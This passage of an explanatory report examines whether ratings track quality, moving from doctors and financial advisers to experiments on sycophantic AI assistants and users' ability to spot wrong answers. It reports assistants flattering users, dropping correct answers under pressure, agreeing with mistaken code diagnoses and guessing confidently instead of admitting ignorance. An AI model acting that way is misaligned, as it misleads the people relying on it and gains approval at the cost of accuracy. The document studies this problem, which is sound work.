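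Timothy Daskivich and colleagues at Cedars-Sinai Medical Center in Los Angeles compared 78 specialists' scores on Yelp, Healthgrades and three other sites with measures of their clinical performance and with reviews by primary care doctors and administrators. They found no strong correlation with any of these, as Becker's Hospital Review reported in *Online physician ratings inaccurately indicate care quality, study shows*. Between 5 and 32 per cent of the doctors in the bottom quarter for performance were also in the bottom quarter for ratings, depending on the site, compared with the 25 per cent expected by chance.

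The sample is small. A quarter of 78 is about 20 doctors, so the range runs from one doctor to six. All of them also practised in the same hospital system, which had presumably turned away the worst candidates, and it is hard to tell good doctors from very good ones by their ratings. But random noise can't fully explain the result, because the sites agreed with each other. The researchers concluded, in words quoted by Healthcare Dive, that the scores "jointly measure a latent construct that is unrelated to performance". Patients on different sites were responding to the same trait in a doctor, which may well have been manner.

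### Financial advisers

It may take decades to learn whether investment advice was good, and a good year for shares can make a poor adviser look competent. Clients therefore have to judge advisers by the advice itself. In *First Impressions Matter* (2016), an experiment by Julie Agnew, Hazel Bateman and colleagues, participants chose which advisers to follow and had incentives to choose well. They more often followed advisers who gave good advice before bad than those who gave bad advice before good.

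An adviser can exploit this by starting with a topic that clients understand. He might tell a new client to pay off her credit card before investing, which she already believes, and later recommend an expensive fund that she can't assess. *First impressions matter* (University of Sydney, 2016) describes such trust as "easily manipulated". In it, Susan Thorp, one of the researchers, calls for higher professional standards.

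It is reasonable to trust someone more after he gets an easy question right, but the order of the advice should make no difference to a client who can judge each piece and remembers it all. A later paper, *Learning and Confirmation Bias* (Agnew, Bateman and colleagues, 2018), attributes the effect to how people treat advice they can't judge.

Suppose a client thinks a new adviser is as likely to be good as bad, and that good advisers get easy questions right 80 per cent of the time and bad ones 40 per cent. After one right answer, she should put the chance that he is good at 67 per cent. After one wrong answer, she should put it at 25 per cent. He then gives advice on a hard topic, and she has no idea whether it is right, so her opinion should not change. If she instead assumes that the advice is as good as his last answer and counts it as further evidence, her 67 per cent rises to 80 and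 her 25 per cent falls to 10, making her much surer of her opinion although she has learned nothing. These numbers are invented, but Agnew and colleagues found in an experiment that almost two thirds of participants made choices consistent with a model of this kind, in which people with limited memory use unclear signals to confirm what they already think.

Real clients can partly protect themselves in ways a short experiment can't reproduce, such as watching their savings for years, asking friends, or dropping an adviser. In the 2016 experiment, people also benefited from their own past experience and used professional credentials as a guide. An assistant's users get plenty of experience, but much of it comes from easy questions, and good answers to those may lead users to trust the assistant more than they should on hard ones.

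To test the quality of real financial advice, Mullainathan, Noeth and Schoar (2012), in *The Market for Financial Advice*, sent advisers trained auditors who presented different investment portfolios. The auditors were actors posing as clients in the Boston area, according to ThinkAdvisor's *Most Advisors Caught Failing Clients in Research Sting* (2012). Some portfolios reflected a habit of buying whatever had recently gone up, which suits advisers' financial interests. Others, such as one made up of index funds with very low fees, suited those interests less.

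These advisers' bad advice seems to have come more from how they earn their money than from a wish to be liked. They agreed with clients when it made them money. They encouraged clients who chased returns, but they also pushed actively managed funds with higher fees on clients who already had a cheap, well-diversified portfolio. An adviser who only wanted to please would have praised that portfolio too.

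The audit measured the advice rather than clients' ratings of it, and it covered only ordinary retail advisers in one city, not those who serve the wealthy. Schoar testified to Congress that when many customers know little about finance, good advisers may struggle to compete with those who attract customers through exaggerated claims. An AI assistant that admits it isn't sure could have the same difficulty in users' ratings.

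### When ratings carry information

An outcome helps a rater judge work only if worse work would have produced a visibly different outcome. A taxi passenger knows that she has arrived and can read the meter, but she can't tell whether the driver took a detour unless she knows the city. Similarly, a user's approval of code is good evidence that it ran, but not that it is secure.

Clients also need to see the outcome of the work before they rate it if their ratings are to reflect that outcome. The calculus students might have ranked their teachers differently a year later, halfway through an engineering course. Universities ask for ratings at the end of term because the students are still there, and an AI assistant's developer has the same reason to ask users right after an answer.

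Repeated use helps users judge an assistant when they can see the results, since any one result may be luck. Someone who cooks from an assistant's recipes every week soon learns whether to trust them, while someone who asks for help with a will may never learn. When users can't see the results, repeated use can make their judgement worse, because each answer they can't check may add to their confidence, as it did for the client whose estimate rose from 67 to 80 per cent.

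People also need something to compare the work with. A patient with one doctor doesn't know what another would have done. Some repair trades publish standard times for common jobs so that customers can check a bill. A second opinion also gives customers a comparison, and it makes exaggeration riskier for the expert, but the customer has to pay for two diagnoses. A second opinion from another assistant costs almost nothing, but both assistants may make the same mistake, as ChatGPT and Copilot did when Which? asked about the £25,000 allowance. If they disagree, the user may still not know which is right, but she knows she needs to look it up.

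## Do people rate agreeable AI assistants above accurate ones?

Researchers can change an AI assistant's instructions without changing the underlying model, then measure how its ratings change. Those who study doctors or teachers have to compare people as they are, and a popular doctor may differ from an unpopular one in many ways.

In most experiments so far, people rated an assistant that agreed with them above one that criticised them. The advantage largely disappears when the agreeable assistant is compared with an ordinary one, which already agrees with users a good deal. Researchers still mostly don't know how much users would mark down a wrong answer, because experiments have nearly always changed agreement and accuracy together or asked about matters with no right answer.

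### Agreement against criticism

Cheng and colleagues also asked participants in their experiment on four personal disputes to rate the replies. They ran two further experiments, for a total of 2,405 people across the three. In one, 801 people read the neutrally worded replies to the same disputes, and the researchers told some that a person had written the reply and others that an AI had. In the other, 800 people discussed a past conflict from their own lives with an assistant for eight rounds.

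Participants rated the quality of affirming replies 9 to 15 per cent higher than that of critical ones, a difference on a seven-point scale of about half a point in the live conversations and 0.6 to 0.9 points for the written disputes. One user might hardly notice half a point, but a developer comparing two versions of an assistant across thousands of ratings would see it clearly. In the first experiment and the live conversations, participants' stated likelihood of returning with similar questions was also 13 per cent higher with affirming replies, and their trust in the model's integrity was 6 to 9 per cent higher.

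In one experiment, people rated replies higher when they thought a human had written them, and they also favored affirming replies. The preference for agreement therefore doesn't seem to be specific to AI, which fits the finding that flattery raises supervisors' ratings of their employees.

The live conversations are weaker evidence about accuracy than they may seem, because the critical version of the assistant was not designed to be accurate. According to the preprint by Cheng and colleagues, the researchers told one version to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable", and the other to treat them as the opposite. The first version endorsed users about as often as commercial assistants do. The second faulted everyone, including users who had done nothing wrong. A participant whose flatmate really had treated her badly would have had good reason to give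 the second version a low rating.

The written disputes come closer to a test of accuracy, since Reddit readers had judged the person asking to be in the wrong. By that standard the critical reply was sounder, but participants still rated it lower. The study had no neutral reply for comparison, so the ratings could reflect a liking for agreement, a dislike of criticism, or both. When Cheng and colleagues tried out neutral replies, readers often took them for approval.

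Tone made little difference to the ratings. After the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons, a warm style affected only trust in the model's integrity, and that effect depended on the reply's verdict. On the usual reading of their regression, an affirming reply raised this trust by about 0.6 points in the neutral style and hardly at all in the warm one. The estimate is only just distinguishable from zero, so it is weak evidence by itself, but another experiment produced a similar pattern.

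### The accuracy–approval gap

Naveed and Fain compared four personas of OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini. The baseline persona had no special instructions. They told the objective persona to be respectful, judge claims on their merits, and hold its position unless the user offered new evidence or a good reason. They instructed the soft-sycophantic persona to support the user and voice any disagreement very gently, and the hard-sycophantic persona to put agreement first, even if that made it less accurate.

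Before involving any users, Naveed and Fain tested the personas on standard sets of questions. All four scored about the same on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge. Their scores differed on TruthfulQA, where a simulated user repeatedly challenged each answer and argued for a different one. Naveed and Fain then randomly assigned 200 people to discuss three policy questions with one of the personas and rate it on five-point scales. The last two columns of the table show how far each persona's ratings exceeded those of the objective one, after adjusting for differences between participants.

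| Persona | General knowledge | Accuracy under pressure | Respect | Satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | 53.0% | 81.9% | – | – |
| Baseline | 54.3% | 59.6% | +0.78 | +0.64 |
| Soft-sycophantic | 53.6% | 44.7% | +0.71 | +0.47 |
| Hard-sycophantic | 53.6% | 8.7% | +0.81 | +0.52 |

The persona that best withstood pressure got the lowest ratings for respect and satisfaction, and people trusted it about half a point less than the baseline. Naveed and Fain call this the *accuracy–approval gap*, meaning that users may give poor ratings to the assistant that most reliably keeps to correct answers.

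The table also shows that the two sycophantic personas gained nothing over the baseline, which may already have been too sycophantic to leave them much room to improve. When a simulated user said "I really like" a piece of work before asking for feedback, the baseline gave more favourable feedback than it otherwise would in 95 per cent of the comparisons that produced a difference, compared with 65 per cent for the objective persona. A company that made its assistant even more sycophantic might therefore lose accuracy without gaining approval.

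The 8.7 per cent accuracy in the table comes from factual questions that only the simulated user asked. The participants were discussing whether a four-day working week should become standard. Checkability was close to zero, because nothing in their conversation could have shown them how the persona answered the factual questions. The gap is good evidence that ratings from one kind of conversation can miss a severe weakness in another, but much weaker evidence that users would forgive the weakness if they saw it.

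Participants may also have rated the objective persona lower because of its tone. Its instructions told it to be respectful, yet participants gave it an average of 3.66 for respect, compared with 4.47 for the hard-sycophantic persona. Because the instructions changed both tone and agreement, Naveed and Fain say they cannot tell which one users objected to. The study had about 50 people per persona, so it could also have missed small differences between the baseline and the sycophantic versions.

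Another possibility is that the objective persona made people doubt themselves. Participants ended 14 per cent of discussions with it less confident of their opinion, compared with 4 per cent for the baseline, although the evidence that confidence loss varied across the four personas was borderline. Losing some confidence in a view on single-use plastics may mean the conversation was worthwhile, but it can also be unpleasant, and a satisfaction score does not separate the two.

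In a second study, 198 other people used the personas to improve two emails, a complaint about the wrong headphones and one about noisy neighbours. They wrote a draft, got feedback at least twice and revised it. People using the objective persona added about 15 words on average, while those using the soft-sycophantic one added about 7. Scores from an automated grader rose by 0.24 to 0.34 points on a five-point scale, but final quality did not differ detectably between personas.

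An honest critic therefore showed no advantage on a task where one might expect it to help. But most adults can already write a passable complaint, so poor feedback could not do much damage. Naveed and Fain cite other research in which sycophantic help made it harder for people to correct their misconceptions on a technical task.

### What users think they are getting

People may choose an agreeable assistant because they think its advice is better, or because they enjoy its company. In *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) asked people about their reasons. Three of these researchers also found that training a model for warmth can make it less accurate.

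In one study, 500 people each described a personal situation and discussed it briefly with three assistants, labelled Model A, B and C. One was sycophantic and affirmed the user's views, one stayed impartial, and one questioned the user's views. All three had the same instructions on tone. When asked which assistant they would most like to continue with, 54.6 per cent of participants picked the sycophantic one, compared with the third expected by chance.

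People who chose the agreeable assistant were more likely than the others to say that it had understood them best, but no more likely to say that it gave the most useful advice. People who chose the challenging assistant more often said that it gave the most objective advice. The two groups appear to have wanted different things from the conversation, and both may have understood what they were getting.

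An earlier study in the series supports this. In it, 391 people discussed a personal situation with either a sycophantic or a neutral assistant, then rated the support they received. The sycophantic assistant scored about half a standard deviation higher for emotional support, and nearly three quarters of a standard deviation higher for validation and recognition of the person's strengths. The two assistants scored almost the same for practical advice and new perspectives. Under a strong halo effect, a pleasant conversation would have raised those ratings too. These users seem to have valued the agreement for itself without letting it change their opinion of the advice, at least when the researchers asked about the two separately.

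A less specific question can merge them again. The longest study divided 1,364 people among the three assistants and a group that used none. Those with an assistant had twelve conversations over three weeks. They chose from topics where easy approval could do harm because somebody was considering or had done something possibly unwise, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. Participants consistently rated conversations with the sycophantic assistant as more "helpful" than those with the other two. Helpfulness can include comfort as well as information, and it is even harder to tell which one a user means by a thumbs-up.

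In the longer study, the sycophantic assistant's appeal did not wear off within three weeks. Users felt increasingly understood by it, even though it remembered nothing between conversations, and this feeling grew faster than it did with the neutral assistant. Their preference for advice from friends and family over advice from the assistant was 0.37 points weaker, on a seven-point scale, than that of the neutral assistant's users.

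Users of the sycophantic assistant were also slightly less satisfied with their dealings with other people (5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70), though they spent no less time with them. The measure was exploratory and the difference is small, but it suggests a harm that ratings of the assistant would miss. Participants received a bonus for completing all the sessions, so their attendance doesn't show whether they would have come back unpaid.

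Lee's Korean-language article *맞장구치는 AI를 고르는 건 사람이다* (2026) describes an experiment that Hall and Hart published in *Computers in Human Behavior* the same year. Each of 438 participants discussed a relationship problem with a chatbot that validated their view, one that challenged it, or a popular model in its default state. People liked and enjoyed the validating chatbot more and were keener to use it again. Those who talked to the challenging one felt they had learned more and wrote longer, more developed messages.

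People's sense that they have learned something is weak evidence that they have, and a chatbot that raises objections naturally draws longer replies. The more informative result may be that the default model had much the same effect as the validating one. As in Naveed and Fain's study, the default assistant was already near the agreeable end of the range.

### When more agreement lowers ratings

Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, found that users can tire of agreement. They gave 1,510 Americans ten decisions each from a set of 30, including how to divide money between savings and shares, how much tax a person owed, and how much of a small sum to give to a stranger. Many of the tasks paid real money, and some had a right answer. Participants first said which way they were leaning. They then decided without an assistant, after chatting with a baseline assistant,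 or after chatting with one instructed to help them feel confident in their leaning and their reasons.

The baseline was already sycophantic. It was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if the argument supported the user's leaning, compared with 59 points for the more sycophantic version. Conlon and Schwardmann sent the same opening messages to 102 other models and found that their baseline was about as sycophantic as the average model.

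Participants rated the more sycophantic assistant as less useful and less enjoyable. They were also slightly less willing to use the same chatbot for a later task, though that result is statistically weak. Their answers about the later task could affect which chatbot they got, because the researchers acted on the answers of a randomly chosen 1 per cent of participants.

This is good evidence that users don't always want more agreement, and it covers far more kinds of decision than the other experiments. It can't show whether they would like less than they get now, because Conlon and Schwardmann did not test a version less sycophantic than the baseline. They suggest that current models may already be close to the level users like best. The extra sycophancy may also have displaced information. On tasks with a right answer, people who used the baseline assistant did somewhat better than people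 who used none, and endorsing a user's first guess leaves less room in a reply for facts such as the tax schedule.

An older experiment found a sharper loss of trust. Carro (2024), in *Flattering to Deceive*, asked 100 people three factual questions, such as the month in which Napoleon died. They gave a first answer, consulted an assistant and then gave a final answer. Consulting the assistant was required for the first question and optional for the other two. Half the people used standard ChatGPT, and half used a version built to agree with whatever they had said. Of the 50 people with standard ChatGPT, 47 used it and followed it throughout, compared with 29 of the 50 with the agreeable version.

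Carro also showed half of each group the correct answer after each question. Among users of the agreeable assistant, self-reported trust fell significantly for those who saw the answers. For those who did not, the change was too small to distinguish from chance. This is consistent with the idea that being able to check answers matters, but with about 25 people in each group, the contrast is suggestive at best.

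Among the users who never saw the correct answers, 16 followed the agreeable assistant throughout, yet 15 of them called its responses unreliable or inaccurate. This suggests that people can keep using an assistant they distrust. Most said they distrusted it because it kept agreeing with them. They had asked a factual question and got their own guess back, which is a fairly obvious sign that something is wrong.

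Carro acknowledges that the agreement was highly exaggerated, so these users could notice it more easily than people talking to a commercial assistant. The study also excluded 70 people, 41 per cent of those who took part. Some had not followed the instructions, and others had used the agreeable version when it malfunctioned and gave accurate answers. Removing the second group means that the remaining users of that version received inaccurate answers more consistently than they would in practice.

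In Sun and Wang's self-driving car experiment, agreement lowered trust when it came with compliments. Every version of the assistant opened with a balanced account. When the tone was neutral, people rated the version that then moved toward their opinion as more authentic than the one that stayed balanced (4.09 versus 3.71 out of 7). When the assistant gave compliments, they rated the version that moved toward their opinion as less authentic (3.55 versus 4.03).

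Sun and Wang think people accept a single friendly signal without scrutiny but wonder about the motive when they see two together. Compliments make an assistant sound friendlier, but they may also make people doubt that it means well, so too much flattery can make it seem less warm.

Compliments also gave people a stronger sense of dealing with somebody, which went with higher trust. Agreement left people less irritated and less inclined to look for flaws. The loss of trust from combining compliments with agreement was estimated indirectly, through perceived authenticity. Participants also saw little difference in tone, rating the complimentary assistant 4.97 for qualities such as friendliness and praise and the neutral one 4.81. Such a small difference makes any effect of tone surprising and is a reason to wait for a replication. However, the weak result on integrity in Cheng and colleagues'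 experiment points the same way, since participants there also trusted an agreeing assistant less when its style was warm than when it was neutral.

### Why the results conflict

Much of the conflict between studies comes from their comparing agreeable assistants with different alternatives. Users tend to rate agreeable assistants above critical ones. Making an assistant more agreeable than the default, however, did not improve its ratings in Naveed and Fain's discussions and lowered them in Conlon and Schwardmann's tasks.

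Whether people prefer agreeable assistants also depends on the subject. The studies by Cheng and colleagues and by Ibrahim and colleagues asked about people's personal lives, where users may largely want to feel understood and there is seldom an answer to check. Carro's participants wanted a fact, and many of Conlon and Schwardmann's could earn money by making a good decision. People choosing colleagues also cared more about competence when their pay depended on it.

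The rating equation from the first section can produce both kinds of result for the same user. Suppose again that wL = 1 and wQ = 2, but Q is now the share of answers that are right. The values of L and Q below are invented.

| Assistant | L | Q | Rating if c = 0.2 | Rating if c = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puts accuracy first | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.66 | 2.10 |
| Default | 0.8 | 0.6 | 1.04 | 2.00 |
| Extra sycophantic | 0.9 | 0.3 | 1.02 | 1.50 |

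The user's tastes are the same in both columns. When she can see little of the difference in accuracy, the default and extra-sycophantic assistants are nearly level and the accurate one is far behind, which is similar to what Naveed and Fain found. When she can see all of the difference, the accurate assistant narrowly leads and the extra-sycophantic one falls well behind, as Carro's did with people who saw the answers.

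The example assumes that liking levels off, so that going from criticism to ordinary agreeableness adds 0.5 to L and going further adds only 0.1. The experiments support that assumption reasonably well, but they didn't measure wQ or c, so they give no basis for choosing particular values for either.

### Tone, agreement and accuracy

Researchers can claim that people prefer an agreeable assistant to an accurate one only if they change one quality while holding the other steady. The experiments differ in how closely they meet this condition.

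| Experiment | Tone | Agreement | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues, written disputes | Varied on its own | Varied on its own | Moved with agreement, taking Reddit's verdict as correct |
| Cheng and colleagues, live conversations | No separate test | Varied | Unknown, since the assistant took a fixed side |
| Sun and Wang | Varied on its own, but slightly | Varied on its own | No right answer |
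| Ibrahim and colleagues, choice of three | Same instructions for all | Varied | No measure |
| Naveed and Fain | Moved with agreement | Varied | Measured on other tasks |
| Conlon and Schwardmann | Moved with agreement | Varied | Right answers for some tasks |
| Carro | Moved with agreement | Varied | Moved with agreement |

Agreement is the best studied of the three. Two teams designed their studies to separate it from tone. Ibrahim and colleagues tried to hold tone steady, although an assistant that keeps taking the user's side will probably sound warmer whatever its instructions are. Tone has been properly tested twice, and both times its effect on trust depended on whether the assistant also agreed with the user.

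None of these experiments tested accuracy separately from agreement. Every reply that was verifiably wrong also took the user's side. Participants who preferred such a reply may not have cared about the error, may not have noticed it, or may have accepted it in exchange for support.

The saver with the ISA question shows how one could separate the effects of accuracy and agreement. She stated a figure of £25,000, so any correct answer had to contradict her. If she had only asked how much she could pay in, an assistant could have answered £20,000 or £25,000 in the same words and tone without agreeing or disagreeing with her. The difference between her ratings of the two answers would be the effect of accuracy alone, which is wQ × c in the equation. It would probably be close to zero unless she knew the limit or looked it up.

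Everyday ratings can't be used to compare agreeable assistants with accurate ones, because users are often right, and an assistant that agrees with them is then both. If the saver had correctly said £20,000 and the assistant had confirmed it, her thumbs-up would have looked the same as the one she gave for the wrong answer.

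## Can users notice when an answer they like is wrong?

Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, compared ratings of right and wrong chatbot answers to questions in which the user offered no opinion or guess for the chatbot to agree with. They showed each of 5,151 American adults a screenshot of one exchange in which a user asked how to care for a snake plant, how fast a pushed block would accelerate, or what dose of labetalol to take for high blood pressure. Some participants saw a right answer and others a wrong one. The wrong answers contained large errors, such as saying to water the snake plant every day or giving a starting dose of labetalol five times too high.

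Participants had to study the screenshot for at least 30 seconds. They then rated the right answers 3.78 out of 5 for accuracy and the wrong ones 3.63.

The researchers then told everyone whether the answer had been right and asked for a final impression of the chatbot. Before they were told, people who had seen a right answer rated the chatbot 0.115 standard deviations higher than people who had seen a wrong one. Afterwards, the gap was 2.395 standard deviations. Dividing the first gap by the second gives a rough estimate of checkability, about 0.05. The same calculation for trust gives 0.04.

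Both estimates are probably too low. Telling people that a chatbot was wrong and then asking what they think of it encourages them to judge it harshly, which inflates the second gap. Participants also had little reason to look anything up, unlike a patient about to take the drug. But even if c were 0.1, the saver with a liking weight of 1 would need an accuracy weight above 10 to choose the plain, correct answer over the pleasant, wrong one.

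Indifference to the truth can't explain the result, since people's opinions changed so much once they knew the truth. Naveed and Fain also cite an international survey in which people mentioned truthfulness more often than any other value they wanted in AI.

Most participants saw some sign of how confident the chatbot was. Among them, the gap between their ratings of right and wrong answers was not detectably wider for physics than for medicine or gardening, though one might expect an error in a calculation to stand out more than an error in a drug dose. The wrong physics answer multiplied force by mass when it should have divided, but the multiplication itself was correct, so a calculator would not have revealed the mistake. The researchers assigned the sign of confidence whether or not the answer was right, and it affected accuracy ratings about as much as being right did. Participants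 in this group rated answers marked as confident 3.77 for accuracy and those marked as unconfident 3.62. They also rated right answers 3.77 and wrong answers 3.62.

### Length and confidence

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, asked people to estimate the chance that a model's answer was correct from its explanation alone. Across random pairs of one right and one wrong answer, participants gave the right answer the higher chance about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The models' internal confidence, which users don't normally see, was higher for the right answer 75% to 78% of the time. It therefore contained information about likely errors that was missing from the models' wording.

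Longer explanations made people more confident in the answers but no better at telling which were right. They could tell better when the researchers matched the wording to the model's confidence, so that a doubtful answer began with "I am not sure". The models were GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o, all now old, and the researchers chose questions that were harder than usual for them. But the results mainly reflect a weakness in the readers, who had little knowledge of their own to check the answers against. When participants overruled a model on a multiple-choice question, they were right 33 per cent of the time, compared with 39 per cent for the model on the same questions.

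Paid raters have the same difficulty. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) told models to write either authoritatively or cautiously, then had crowdworkers mark the errors. When the researchers carefully checked a sample themselves, they found that the crowdworkers had missed many factual errors, and more of them in assertive answers. Assertiveness also correlated with ratings of overall quality (0.68), although good answers may simply sound more assertive.

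An attention check on the raters found what looks like a halo effect. Some of the answers belonged to a different question. Raters correctly marked these as irrelevant, but also as less factual, even though an answer's relevance doesn't affect whether it is true.

Later research suggests that seeing an AI's answer can raise people's confidence more than their accuracy. In *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias* (2025), people who saw a model's answer and its stated confidence became more accurate, from about 62 to 70 per cent, but their own confidence rose from about 69 to 85 per cent. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports that this effect persists even when the advice is wrong and people have an incentive to be accurate. People who are reluctant to admit they don't know are also unlikely to leave a rating blank.

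Patients may judge medical advice by the wrong signs. *Designing Medical Chatbots where Accuracy and Acceptability are in Conflict* (2026) describes interviews in urban India in which people expected a consultation to end in treatment. When one chatbot advised rest, a participant called it "too passive". Patients can easily see whether they got a prescription, but a prescription may be the worse answer for an illness that passes by itself.

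Training helps people notice wrong answers, though less than one would hope. In *Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots* (2025), Indian community health workers followed 85 per cent of a chatbot's correct advice in fairly clear-cut cases, and 59 per cent of its incorrect advice. The gap was 26 percentage points, compared with 100 for perfect judgement.

### Failures that users blame on something else

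People fixing a program can run it, so they should notice bad advice within minutes. In *Invisible Saboteurs*, Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2025) gave 24 undergraduates two machine-learning programs to improve, each with four planted mistakes. The students had 10 to 15 minutes for each program, and used a sycophantic chatbot on one program and a less sycophantic chatbot on the other. Both chatbots used OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and performed about equally well on questions that contained no misconception. When a student misdiagnosed a problem, the sycophantic chatbot tended to agree, while the other tended to correct the student.

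The students scored 49 per cent on average with the less sycophantic chatbot and 5 per cent with the sycophantic one, on a scale where the program as supplied scores 0 and a fully repaired one scores 100. The 5 per cent was too little to distinguish from no improvement. Yet the students' ratings of the two chatbots for helpfulness, reliability and enjoyment did not differ significantly. When the researchers asked what differences they had noticed, 7 of the 24 students mentioned something like agreeableness, 5 mentioned other differences such as formatting or depth of explanation, and 12 had noticed none.

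The study had only 24 students, so it could have missed a moderate difference in ratings. It also encouraged them to write down their theories and share them with the chatbot, because in trial runs the two versions behaved alike when someone simply asked what was wrong with the code. Many real users ask without offering a theory, so the harm in ordinary use may be smaller.

The students could display their program's scores as they worked, and they reported less improvement with the sycophantic chatbot. But several attributed any difference to themselves. One thought he had asked it irrelevant questions, and another thought it had offered no alternatives because he hadn't asked for any. Users who blame themselves for a failure won't rate the assistant lower for it. For ratings, checkability therefore has to include whether users trace a bad result back to the answer that caused it.

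One student rejected a correct diagnosis from the less sycophantic chatbot, kept believing his own, and gave the chatbot a low rating for reliability. His c was negative, as it would be for a saver who is wrongly certain that the ISA allowance is £25,000.

Earlier research had found that programmers' preferences were a doubtful guide to how much a model helped them. In *The RealHumanEval*, Mozannar, Chen and colleagues (2024) had 243 people, mostly students, write code with one of seven models or without AI. People using CodeLlama-34b finished each task about a minute faster than those without AI, while people using the smaller CodeLlama-7b were slightly slower. Yet programmers accepted 5 per cent of the larger model's suggestions and 9 per cent of the smaller one's, and rated the larger model less helpful (3.3 out of 10, compared with 4.2). They complained that the larger model's chat was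 slow and that its suggestions ignored the rest of the code.

Some of those differences could be due to chance, and the programmers did give their highest ratings to the strongest model, GPT-4o. Their later behaviour was also more informative than their first reaction. Accepted suggestions from the larger model were more likely to stay in the code over the next minute than those from the smaller one, which fits the measured time savings.

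Experienced programmers can also misjudge how much AI helps them. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), a trial by the research group METR, 16 developers completed 246 tasks on software they knew well. They took 19 per cent longer when they could use AI but believed afterwards that it had saved them 20 per cent. Tools have improved a lot since, so the slowdown is probably out of date, but programmers may be no better at estimating AI's effect on their time. They can also underestimate the help. *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (2026) compares this trial with one in which programmers finished a short, self-contained task 56 per cent faster with GitHub Copilot but estimated their gain at about 35 per cent.

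### Who checks, and when

Nearly all users say they check answers at least sometimes. In Warren and colleagues' survey of 1,000 Americans who use AI, 39 said they never did and 14 said they always did.

*The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026) recorded whether people looked things up when a chatbot gave them an answer. Each of 199 participants answered six hard multiple-choice questions, such as which South American country has the second-highest plant biodiversity. They saw a chatbot's answer to each question, and half of these answers were right. Participants earned ten pence a question and could search the web freely, and a browser extension logged the pages they opened. 82 participants consulted an ordinary website for all six questions, and 63 did so for none.

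People were about as likely to check a right answer as a wrong one, apparently because wrong answers didn't look suspicious enough to prompt a search. Checking was mostly a personal habit, and people who trusted chatbots more checked less.

Half the participants used a warm version of the chatbot, which opened with "Amazing question!" and used emojis. The researchers made its prepared answers by rewording the neutral ones, so the content was the same. When the answer was wrong, the warm version roughly doubled the odds that a participant would agree with it. It seems to have raised agreement with right answers nearly as much, though that result narrowly missed statistical significance. Warmth may therefore make people more willing to agree with an assistant whether or not it is right. Warmth had no clear effect on how many questions participants got right.

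Users who opened more websites did not give better answers either. The researchers had picked questions on which online sources conflict, so a search often turned up the same misleading claim. One visit to the tax authority's site would settle an easier question, such as the size of the ISA allowance.

### Why better models don't remove the problem

Yazan and colleagues first planned to use questions that earlier models had failed, but current models could answer most of them. The researchers had to write harder questions, on which sources disagree or a detail is easy to miss. Users may face the same change, because as models improve, the remaining errors will tend to be on questions where a quick search doesn't help.

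Checking also becomes less worthwhile as errors become rarer. Suppose each check takes three minutes. A user who checks every answer finds an error about every 15 minutes if one answer in five is wrong, but only every two and a half hours if one in 50 is. Most people would sensibly stop checking at the lower error rate, and would then rate the remaining wrong answers as if they were right.

Even leading models differ greatly in what they do when they don't know an answer. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026) tests models on difficult factual questions. Its "hallucination rate" is how often a model gives a wrong answer, rather than a partial one or none, on the questions it fails to answer correctly. The rate was 4 per cent for Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 11 per cent for Gemini 4 Carbon. The firm reported a rate of 59 per cent for GPT-6.2 Astra in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the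 Intelligence Index* (November 2026).

Users probably could not see how much more often one model guesses wrongly than another. Two models might each know the answers to 60 questions out of 100, but one guesses wrongly on 59 per cent of the rest and the other on 4 per cent. The guesser gives 60 right answers and about 24 wrong ones, and declines to answer 16 questions. The cautious model gives 60 right answers and about 2 wrong ones, and declines 38. A user who can't spot errors sees one assistant answer 84 questions and the other 62, and may well conclude that the guesser knows more.

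Ratings may then favour the model that guesses. Hosking and colleagues studied ten kinds of error and found that refusing a reasonable request lowered overall ratings the most, while factual errors lowered them much less. An honest "I don't know" disappoints the user in a similar way to a refusal, though it isn't quite one. In everyday use the two models would look more alike, because people mostly ask questions that both can answer. A user could test them on a subject she knows well, where she would notice the guesses.

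### Where errors do show

Users catch some errors. In the survey by Warren and colleagues, 81 per cent said they had received inaccurate information from a chatbot in the previous 30 days. The survey couldn't capture errors they didn't notice.

Sources can help users judge an AI's answers, but only if users open them. Warren and colleagues cite an experiment in which people who checked the sources behind an AI's answers became better at judging when to rely on it, though they still accepted some wrong answers. In the study by Yazan and colleagues, only 1 per cent of the ordinary web pages people opened came from the chatbot's links, perhaps because a search button was right beside the chatbot.

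*Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023) found that explanations also help, except when they are wrong but convincing. Participants who misjudged a claim were still fairly confident, averaging above 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1. Knowing how chatbots work may protect users better. In Yazan and colleagues' study, participants who knew more about chatbots got more questions right when the chatbot was wrong.

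How people discover an error, and how long it takes them, depends on the task. The table uses these studies for the tasks they cover and, for the rest, describes how people usually discover such errors.

| Task | How an error shows | When | What can hide it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | It crashes or fails a test | Seconds to minutes | No test covers the fault |
| Arithmetic | The user redoes the sum | At once, if she does it | The sum is right but the formula is wrong |
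| Facts with sources | The source contradicts the answer | Minutes, if she opens it | Sources conflict or repeat the error |
| Improving a program or analysis | The results disappoint | By the end of the task | The user blames herself |
| Medical advice | A pharmacist objects, or the patient gets worse | Hours to months | Most minor illnesses pass anyway |
| Tax and legal advice | An official letter or a dispute | Months to years | Nobody ever looks into it |
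| Advice on a quarrel | The other person's reaction | Days to years | There may be no agreed right answer |

One answer can belong in several rows. If the saver asked for a spreadsheet dividing her £25,000 between cash and shares, she could open it, see that it worked and check that the columns added up. These checks would give her good reason to approve of the spreadsheet, but they wouldn't reveal that she is allowed to pay in only £20,000.

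## What do thumbs-up buttons and head-to-head votes reward?

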